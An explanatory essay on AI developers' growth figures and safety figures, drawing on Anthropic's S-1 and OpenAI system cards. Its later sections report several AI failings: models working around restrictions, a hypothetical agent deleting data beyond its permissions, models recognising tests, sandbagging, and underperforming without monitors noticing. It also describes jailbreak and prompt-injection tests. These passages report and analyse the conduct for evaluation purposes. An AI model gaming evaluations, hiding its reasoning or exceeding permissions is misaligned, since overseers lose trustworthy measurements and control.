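# Safety figures and growth figures in AI developers' public disclosures

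## What growth figures and safety figures measure

Companies that develop AI models publish two broad kinds of numbers about themselves. Growth figures describe the size of the business. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both announce their revenue and how many people or firms use their products. Safety figures include how a model behaved in tests and how many accounts the developer closed for misuse. Do developers report how often their products cause harm as regularly and exactly as they report users and revenue?

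"Safety figure" covers at least six different things. Only one, the harm rate, measures how often something happens among real users, and even that may count warning signs rather than harm.

### Growth metrics

A growth metric measures the size or growth of a business. Examples include revenue, weekly users (the people who used a product at least once in a given week) and tokens processed, which measures volume. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to *Anthropic's IPO* in Daily Sabah.

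Run rate needs more care. It is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, which is a different thing from revenue that a company actually booked in a year. Anthropic defined its own version in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. The National Law Review, in *Anthropic's S-1*, reproduces the formula:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

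Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the result is roughly a year's revenue if every four weeks go like the last four. An invented company with $1 billion of usage fees in the window and $200 million a month from subscriptions has a run rate of $15.4 billion. If one large customer adds a one-off job worth $100 million in those four weeks, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, though the company has earned only $100 million more and the customer may never return. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) likewise notes that one strong month can quickly push up Anthropic's run rate.

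### Five properties of a usable figure

Few growth metrics have all five features that make a metric usable to an outsider: a fixed definition, a stated denominator, a regular reporting period, comparability between companies, and an outside check or legal liability.

*Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers the metrics that companies report to investors alongside their accounts. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes to clients, the SEC generally expects a company to define each metric clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. According to another JD Supra note, the company should also disclose any change in how it calculates the metric. One of the guidance's own examples is the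 number of account holders affected by data breaches. This metric counts people exposed to harm, so the same rules can apply to safety figures and business metrics.

The guidance applies to SEC filings, but AI developers have mostly announced their run rates elsewhere. Anthropic had been announcing its run rate for months when, in May 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) had to point his readers to a leaked description of the formula.

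Unlike a plain revenue figure, a percentage means nothing without a denominator, the total against which cases are counted. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* highlights Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. The denominator is revenue, so the figure doesn't measure the share of customers who misuse Claude or the share of use that hurts anyone. A few very heavy users could account for most of that revenue, and Mint thinks the group probably includes rival AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. A simple count is similarly clearer with a stated threshold. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers "with $100,000 or more of revenue" over the preceding twelve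 months. Without that threshold, "customers" could include anyone who ever paid for a month.

Quarterly accounts cover the same three months every year, but companies have tended to publish run rates when they had something else to announce. Willison found Anthropic's run rates in announcements from February, April and May 2026, including one about a funding round and one about a partnership with Google and Broadcom. The National Law Review points out that even in the S-1, the accounts run to the end of September and the run rate to the end of October.

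Run rates do worst on comparability. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that the two companies use similar formulas but count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer buys $100 worth of a model through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, Anthropic books the whole $100 and lists Microsoft's share as a cost, while OpenAI books only its own cut, $20. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The effect can be very large. OpenAI gave investors two run rates for September 2026 that were about $20 billion apart, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic (*OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026).

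Independent accountants audit a company's annual accounts, but the interim accounts in Anthropic's filing are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and Ehsan reports Anthropic's own warning that nobody has independently verified its run rate. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy. US law does let investors sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement, but that particular liability does not apply to a run rate in a blog post.

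It would be unfair to hold safety figures to an ideal of financial reporting that growth figures do not meet. A run rate like the one Anthropic announced in early 2026 had no published definition, fixed schedule or auditor, and was hard to compare with other figures. These criteria are still a reasonable test for safety figures, as long as readers remember that growth figures often fail it.

### Six kinds of safety figure

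A safety metric is any published figure or rating meant to show how safe a model or service is. The six kinds measure different things, and a model or service can do well on one and badly on another.

A test score is the share of prepared test prompts on which a model behaves as its developer wants. Developers usually publish test scores in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new version of GPT-5 scored 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 91% score therefore does not mean that ChatGPT gets 9% of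 all conversations about self-harm and suicide wrong.

A safety level is a developer's rating of a model against its own thresholds for dangerous capability or required safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo found a new passage in the risk factors of the amended S-1, in which Anthropic warns that it may "imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Such statements concern what models can do and which precautions should follow, and they don't measure how often models cause harm. A model can move up a level without having harmed anybody, and many conversations with a low-level model can still go badly.

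Content-level figures, also called semantic reporting, measure what people discuss with a model rather than how much they use it. An invented example is "Eight per cent of last month's conversations concerned health." Token counts don't provide this information, because the number of tokens could double in a month without anyone outside the company knowing whether the extra text was homework, tax advice or malicious code. A content-level figure is not itself a finding about safety, since a conversation about health may go well or badly, but it does show how much of the model's use is in an area where something could go wrong.

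A harm rate, or prevalence, is the share of real users, conversations or messages in which a defined harm or warning sign appears. Developers typically estimate it with a classifier, a model that labels text automatically and whose errors can greatly affect the estimate when the harm or sign is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures can't be used to check each other, because one is a share of users and the other a share of messages, and only the message figure includes implicit signs.

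Neither percentage measures how often ChatGPT did harm. The 0.15% includes people in despair who received a good answer and a crisis line number. Estimating harm would require at least the share of those conversations in which the model answered badly. OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards fell by 65% in real use, but it did not give the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and outsiders cannot tell from the post which is closer to the truth.

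This harm rate is about level with a run rate on the five properties, though I think it is slightly better defined than the run rates of early 2026. OpenAI described what it was looking for and stated both denominators. But it set no date for the next estimate, warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, and named no outside body that had checked the count. Clinicians reviewed the areas of concern and graded the model's answers, but that is not a check on the count.

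An enforcement count is the number of actions a developer took, such as accounts banned or reports sent to the authorities. An invented example is "We banned 5,000 accounts for fraud last quarter." Enforcement counts rise when misuse rises, but also when the developer hires more reviewers or tightens a rule, so readers cannot tell from the count alone whether an increase is good or bad news.

A safety incident report describes a single event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. A useful report gives the date, the system, the damage and the response. In an invented example, a coding assistant with permission only to read a customer's database deleted part of it on 3 March, and the developer restored the data the next day and withdrew the tool. By contrast, in the first of the 88 risk factors in its S-1, which Mint quotes, Anthropic states that its models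 have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. The sentence is candid, but it gives no date, model or count, while the same filing gives quarterly revenue to the nearest million dollars.

### Rates and counts

Growth complicates the reading of any harm rate. Suppose a chatbot's weekly users double over a year while the share of them who show some warning sign falls by a quarter (all the numbers are invented):

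| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harm rate | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Affected users each week | 200,000 | 300,000 |

Suppose a developer's user base doubles while the share of users affected by a safety problem falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. The developer can truthfully announce that the rate fell by 25%, but the number of affected people rose by 50%, because the count is users multiplied by the rate, and 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. To keep the count the same, the rate would have to halve, to 0.1%.

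Whether the rate or the count is more useful depends on the question. Somebody comparing two versions of a model needs the rate, because the more popular version can have a higher count without being less safe. A health service staffing a crisis line needs the count. A fast-growing company's rate will nearly always look better than its count, which is a reason to ask for both.

OpenAI published its estimates as percentages. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, from the Australian Psychological Society, converts them to numbers of people using the figure of 800 million weekly users. On that basis, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, and the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania are 560,000. Adding these counts would include some people twice, since OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because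 the same person may appear in many weeks. The user figure is itself a growth metric, rounded and stated as "more than" 800 million, so the number of people in distress can be no more exact than the company's latest announced user figure.

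## What developers tell investors and the public about growth and risk

OpenAI gave the figure of 800 million weekly users in an announcement, not in a set of accounts, and private AI companies have published most of their growth figures that way. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October was a large exception. Until then, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, investors had no audited earnings, gross margin or cash flow for the company, and did not know how much of its revenue came from its largest customers. The filing gave them detailed accounts and 93 pages on risks. Almost all the warnings that reporters quoted from those pages are in words rather than figures.

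### Users, revenue and tokens

How regularly a developer publishes growth figures depends mostly on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all file accounts every quarter. Independent accountants audit the annual accounts and review the other three quarterly accounts less closely. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which took on the same duties when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic went public in November, and OpenAI is still private.

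Even the listed companies publish few audited figures about AI models specifically. In their accounts for 2025, Alphabet spread the income from its Gemini models across advertising, subscriptions and cloud services, and Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, in the same segment as Facebook and Instagram. Auditors check Alphabet's total revenue, but people outside the company can't tell how much of it came from Gemini.

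Most figures on AI use come from executives, who choose which ones to mention when they present quarterly results. Auditors don't check these figures. In October 2025, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users and Google's products processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users. OpenAI announced that month that it had 800 million weekly users and processed 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

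Those numbers are a year old and probably far too low by now, but they show how poorly the units match. Somebody who opens a chatbot once a month is counted every month by Google and Meta, which report monthly users, but only one week in four by OpenAI, which reports weekly users. OpenAI's six billion tokens a minute is about 260 trillion a month, or a fifth of Google's total. However, Google's total includes text that its models write for search results, while OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. xAI's January 2026 figure is even harder to use, because it combines Grok and the social network X into about 600 million monthly users, including people who read posts on X but have never opened Grok.

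The public still learns about OpenAI's revenue mainly through run rates, such as the two for September 2026 that differed by about $20 billion. OpenAI's draft registration statement is confidential. The SEC lets companies submit a draft for private staff comments, as long as they publish the document at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, OpenAI had planned to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company delayed the listing to address safety concerns. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that the listing could now come as early as 2027. The delay also postpones the day when OpenAI has to publish its accounts and risk factors.

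### Growth in Anthropic's filing

The first version of Anthropic's S-1 included accounts only to the end of June. An amendment of 2 November added the third quarter. Revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, growing by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) leads with that slowdown. Readers can see it only because Anthropic measured the same thing over equal, consecutive periods.

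The main growth figures that reporters took from the filing and its amendments are these:

| Figure | Latest value | Date or period | Earlier value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | $1.38 billion a year earlier |
| Run rate | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | $71 billion a month earlier |
| Customers with at least $100,000 of revenue over 12 months | More than 11,900 | 30 September 2026 | More than 950 a year earlier |
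| Net revenue retention | About 900% | 30 September 2026 | |
| Revenue per employee over 12 months | More than $6.6 million | 30 September 2026 | $1.4 million a year earlier |

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* explains that net revenue retention tracks how existing customers' spending changes. On the usual definition, 900% means that a group of customers who spent $100 million in the earlier period spent $900 million in the later one, counting those who left as spending nothing. Anthropic booked about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, so its $81 billion run rate is more than twice what it had earned in any full year.

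Every figure in the table is a growth metric. Reporters pick out what interests investors, so their selection doesn't prove that Anthropic left safety metrics out of its filing. Mint lists Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September among the signs of a productive company. Anthropic also lists the use of AI to build AI as a risk, warning that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story. In this coverage, Anthropic puts a number on Claude's coding work but not on the risk that safeguards will fall behind.

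Detailed accounts also let outsiders correct mistakes. Business Today blamed Anthropic's $80 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 largely on the cost of computing. Using the S-1, the newsletter thezvi traces about $72 billion of the loss to a rise in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. This accounting charge grew because investors valued the company more highly. Anyone can settle the disagreement by checking the itemised loss. Outsiders who doubt a developer's claim that a model has become safer usually have nothing similar to check.

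Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. It and existing shareholders eventually sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

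On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of models for "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* carries the full statement, which has no threshold or measurement, so a shareholder couldn't use it to check whether he kept the promise. The accounts Anthropic must now file every quarter don't help either, because they cover only its finances.

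### The 88 risk factors

Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1, or 28%. SpaceX's takes up about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, according to Reuters reporters Wang and Soni, who compared it with a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. That draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the company's business.

Page counts are a poor measure of candour. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so it faces different risks, and a company can lengthen the risk section by repeating itself. thezvi found a lot of repetition and boilerplate in Anthropic's S-1.

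CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warnings that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist being shut down. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton School thinks Anthropic's case is different because the company wants money for a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

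thezvi makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and by treating misbehaving models as an ordinary engineering problem. These views are compatible. The section is far more alarming than what most companies tell investors, and it is milder than what some of Anthropic's own staff believe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Wang and Soni report. Investors would surely have noticed a number like that in a prospectus, whether or not they believed it.

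The law partly explains why risk sections are long and mostly free of numbers. The SEC requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, but it doesn't require them to estimate how likely each one is. Specific warnings also help a company in court if investors later claim that it misled them, so its lawyers have a strong reason to add warnings but little reason to include probabilities.

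Courts push companies to admit what has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network Google+, and Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed investors to sue over this, because a warning that something *could* happen may mislead readers if it already has. That is probably one reason Anthropic's first risk factor begins with how its models "have in the past behaved". The rule gives companies a reason to say that an event has occurred, but much less reason to say how many times.

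Other developers also describe their risks to investors in words rather than figures. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that two Grok features, a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, raise the risk of explicit content, misinformation and non-consensual imagery. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta warn in their annual reports that AI products may produce harmful or inaccurate output, which could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or damage to their reputations. These warnings show which harms concern each company's lawyers, but readers can't use them to rank the companies by how often the harms occur.

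The lack of published rates makes AI harms harder to insure. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity or the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers normally set premiums by estimating how often a loss happens and how much it costs, and for car accidents they have decades of records on both. Published harm rates and incident counts would help insurers begin to estimate the more ordinary AI harms, though not a catastrophe that has never happened.

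### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it found to be breaking its rules. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, applies those percentages to nine-month revenue of $33.242 billion and gets $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

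Anthropic earned this money because it books revenue as it provides the service and usually discovers violations later. In a hypothetical example, a reseller uses $2 million worth of Claude in June, and Anthropic records that amount as June revenue. Its monitoring flags the account in August, and after an investigation it cuts off access in September. The June revenue stays on the books and is also counted in the estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic calls this gap between service and enforcement common across the industry. It also warns that some customers get around a ban by opening replacement accounts, in which case Anthropic continues to earn revenue from them.

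EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the figure covers use that violated Anthropic's "usage policies or commercial terms". Usage policies forbid things like building weapons or breaking into other people's computers, while commercial terms cover matters such as who may resell access. A company in an unsupported country that pays a middleman for Claude and uses it to write invoices has broken the rules without hurting anybody, but its spending is included in the figure along with that of criminals.

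It is unclear how the total divides between the two, and Anthropic didn't identify the customers. Some may be rival laboratories engaged in distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the November amendment added no detail on how much revenue distillation brings in. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, from a Russian marketing news site, includes unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries, including Russia, among the violations. Vedomosti's headline attributes the whole sum to buyers of such grey-market access, but the estimate has no breakdown to support that.

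The figure cannot serve even as a rough harm rate, because Anthropic's revenue is spread so unevenly across its customers. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the 11,900 or so large customers brought in $26.1 billion over twelve months, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. At those averages, the low end of the estimate, $1.66 billion, could come from about 750 large customers or about 7 million small ones. The same 5% could therefore mean that 6% of large customers and no small ones broke the rules, or that 18% of small customers and no large ones did.

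A revenue share also leaves out harm that involves no revenue or no breach of the rules. Someone who uses the free version of Claude to plan a fraud doesn't affect the share, because they pay nothing. The share also leaves out a dangerous answer given to a paying customer in a mental health crisis, because that customer hasn't broken any rule.

Later estimates will be hard to interpret too. Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September and expects the share to shrink as it removes violators. It also says the estimate may change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed. If the next figure is 4%, enforcement has probably worked, but a figure of 9% could mean either that violations grew or that Anthropic got better at finding them.

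Even so, the estimate is more usable than many safety figures because it has a stated denominator and period and appears in a document for which investors can hold Anthropic liable. The company published it as a financial warning that stricter enforcement may slow revenue growth, but did not forecast losing all of this business. If Anthropic repeats the estimate in later reports with the same definition, and separates dangerous use from breaches of commercial terms, outsiders could track changes over time.

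### Spending on safety

Developers also publish figures on how much effort they put into safety. Wang and Soni found no amount for safety research in Anthropic's draft prospectus. They did report a separate statement by Anthropic, from September 2026, that safety work took up roughly 6% of its computing for AI research during one sampled week in July.

Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which puts them at about $18.8 billion. Six per cent of that, $1.1 billion, is not what Anthropic spent on safety, because the total includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which is not research. The 6% also leaves out salaries and describes only one week.

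The definition of safety work matters at least as much. Testing a model for dangerous skills before release would clearly qualify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company could reasonably count it as safety work and another as product development. Without a shared definition, a rival's 10% could represent less safety work than Anthropic's 6%.

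Even a perfectly defined safety share of computing would measure an input. A hospital might double its budget for infection control because infections are falling and it wants to finish the job, or because they are out of control, so patients need to know the infection rate. Similarly, a developer might raise safety's share because it has found a promising method or because its latest model keeps misbehaving. A falling share can be just as ambiguous. If research computing triples while safety's share drops from 6% to 4%, computing for safety doubles.

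Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear and that it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It also warned that models may detect when they are being tested, which limits what it can learn about their safety. A figure for safety effort is still useful for checking a company's priorities, particularly if the company has promised to spend more. It would be more useful if developers published it every quarter, covering the whole quarter, and gave the amount of computing as well as the share.

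### Whether securities law calls for safety figures

The key test in US securities law is whether information is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. No fixed percentage defines materiality. Accountants often use 5% as a first screen for errors in accounts, but in 1999 the SEC's staff warned them against relying on it alone because smaller errors can also be material.

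For events that may or may not happen, the Supreme Court added a test in 1988 that weighs two things together:

importance to investors ≈ probability of the event × size of its effect on the company

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue sees a 20% chance that a court will force it to withdraw a companion chatbot that earns $10 billion a year. A reasonable investor would want to know about that expected loss of $2 billion a year. If the chatbot earned only $10 million a year, the expected loss would be $2 million and would hardly matter to investors, even if that smaller product had hurt more people.

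The test measures harm to the company, so harm to others counts only when it leads to lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new rules for the company. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning would become material to an investor if, for instance, courts began to hold the company responsible for its answers to those users. Anthropic's 5% to 7% estimate meets the test much more easily because it directly concerns revenue the company may lose. The SEC also requires companies to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, and tighter enforcement against customers who account for a twentieth of sales fits that description well.

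The SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics could cover a harm rate, but it mainly governs how companies present the metrics they disclose and does not list metrics that everyone must publish. A developer that put a harm rate in a filing would have to follow the guidance's rules on definitions and methods, and would also need reliable internal controls over the number. It can reduce this work by publishing the number in a blog post instead, or avoid it by not publishing the number.

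The argument for disclosing a safety metric is stronger when managers use it to run the business. Under older SEC guidance, companies should discuss the key indicators that management uses, if they are material. Suppose a developer's executives review a harm rate every month and have twice held back a major release because of it. The harm rate has then affected revenue, so the case for telling investors about it is much stronger than for a number that only the research team sees.

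Company law may require more than securities law here. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The company states that purpose on the cover of its S-1 as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware requires such companies to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well they have promoted their purpose, including the standards they used and "objective factual information" based on those standards. OpenAI's main operating company took the same legal form in October 2025. A board chooses its own standards, so it could report harm rates, but it could also satisfy the rule with figures on research funding or charitable projects.

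## Safety test results published with each model

A board that wanted factual information on safety for its shareholders could start with test scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish in system cards. The cards can appear more often than quarterly accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. The scores also look exact, sometimes to a hundredth of a percentage point. But the developer, which wants to sell the model, usually picks the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish.

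### How a developer makes a test score

The developer starts by choosing prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two main sources. Many prompts came from real conversations that OpenAI's existing models had not yet handled well. Others came from attacker models, AI systems that OpenAI had instructed to get past the defences of its older models.

Next the developer runs the model on the prompts, and the settings can change the result. OpenAI tested Astra's answers to harmful requests without the separate filters its products use. When it tested answers to users under 18, it left on the extra protections for those users.

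A grader then marks each answer as acceptable or not under the developer's policy. The grader is usually another language model, though people grade some sets, as clinicians did for OpenAI's mental health conversations. Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of the bad answers but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, the measured failure rate will be about 1.9%. More than half of the flagged answers will be good.

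Finally, the developer turns the marks into a share, and must decide what counts as one case. In most of its tests, OpenAI grades only the model's last reply, but in simulated long conversations about mental health, it reports the share of all the model's messages that follow policy. If a model gives one dangerous reply in each of ten conversations of twenty replies, it scores 95% by message and 0% by conversation.

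Chance also affects the score, because the prompts are only a sample of those the developer could have used. For a score *p* on *n* independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 91% on 1,000 prompts has a margin of about 1.8 percentage points. The formula for this margin doesn't work when a model never fails, but a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs. A model that passes all 300 runs of a test could therefore fail 1% of the time. The margin covers only chance, not errors from a bad grader or a mistake in the set-up. On 22 September, nineteen days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the test.

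### Five common tests

The simplest test gives a model requests that the developer forbids, such as a request for help making an illegal drug, and measures the share of acceptable answers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, an outsider's summary of the model's 2026 system card. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.27%. Almost all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Anthropic had only just added that category, and without it the two models would have scored about the same.

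A model that refuses everything would score 100% on that test, so developers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of these requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. The two tests need to be read together. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model the company tested, but also refused malicious requests least often.

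Jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attackers can keep trying, so in another test OpenAI lets an attacker adapt to the model's replies and counts a success only if the model resists every attempt.

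Hallucination tests measure how often a model states something false as fact. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives the most recent standalone rate covered here. An updated GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 52% on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The questions are hard, and the model had no web access. For the Astra card, OpenAI instead used conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol.

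Prompt injection is an attack through material that the model reads while doing a job. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's internal test, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, an outside company that builds attacks on AI systems, instead estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed, and got 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over fifteen attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, so a model with that result could also be described as resisting over 99% of attacks.

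### Why 99% on a test is not 1% in real use

Most of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's Astra card has four tests of whether a model works around a restriction, and before any extra safeguards GPT-5.6 Sol had a very different failure rate on each:

| Test | How often GPT-5.6 Sol worked around the restriction |
| --- | --- |
| Realistic office tasks | 0.4% |
| Tasks in which a second model has just blocked a command | 5% |
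| Very hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat | 55.4% |
| Office tasks that run into a warning or a denied login | 64% |

None of these figures measures how often Sol ignores restrictions overall. OpenAI picked the hacking exercises because they were the hardest it had, and most of the warnings in the last test were meant to prevent low-stakes problems. OpenAI repeats its 2025 caveat that error rates on hard prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

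The same warning applies to a score of 99%. If a service has a billion conversations a week and one in a thousand resembles the hard test prompts, a model that fails on 1% of those will fail 10,000 times a week. If it also fails in just 0.01% of ordinary conversations, that adds about 100,000 failures. The test score would then reflect only about a tenth of the total. Estimating that total requires a harm rate from real use, although some developers now also build tests from samples of real traffic.

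Hard prompts also distort comparisons between an old model and a new one. Suppose two models each fail one prompt in ten, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer tests both on the prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts have some of this problem, because its attacker models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this is why the older models score lower. Astra is probably still harder to jailbreak, since it also did better against attackers that adapted to each model.

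Tests also become saturated over time, which means that nearly every recent model scores close to 100% and the test can't show which one is better. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests for this reason. Astra scored 99.99% on a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, so that test is now saturated too. Replacing saturated tests with harder ones is sensible, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. If a developer's score was 99% last year on an easy test and is 85% this year on a hard one, the model may have got better or worse. OpenAI handles this by running older models on the new tests, and it tells readers not to compare the results with scores from previous cards. Companies do much the same when they change how they calculate revenue and restate earlier years.

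### Models that recognise a test

A test score is also a reliable guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that models may detect testing, which gives reason to doubt this. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves well only 90% of the time when it believes the situation is real. Its score will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98%, so the developer will see a failure rate of 2% when the rate in real use is 10%.

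To check whether a model recognises tests, developers read, among other things, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's card to stress that it measures only metagaming the model puts into words. A model that recognises a test without saying so in writing would not be counted. OpenAI also found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does.

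The problem of models recognising tests seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most tests of whether a model stays within its instructions. thezvi argues that equal scores are a sign of decline if the newer model recognises more tests, which is reasonable if models behave better when they recognise a test.

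A model that recognizes a test could also seem less capable than it is. On OpenAI's own tests of dangerous biological skills, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one set and slightly better on a harder set, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back because it sensed a test, but this is a guess, and the results could also differ because the tests measure different skills. OpenAI has shown only that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform, can do so without its monitors noticing.

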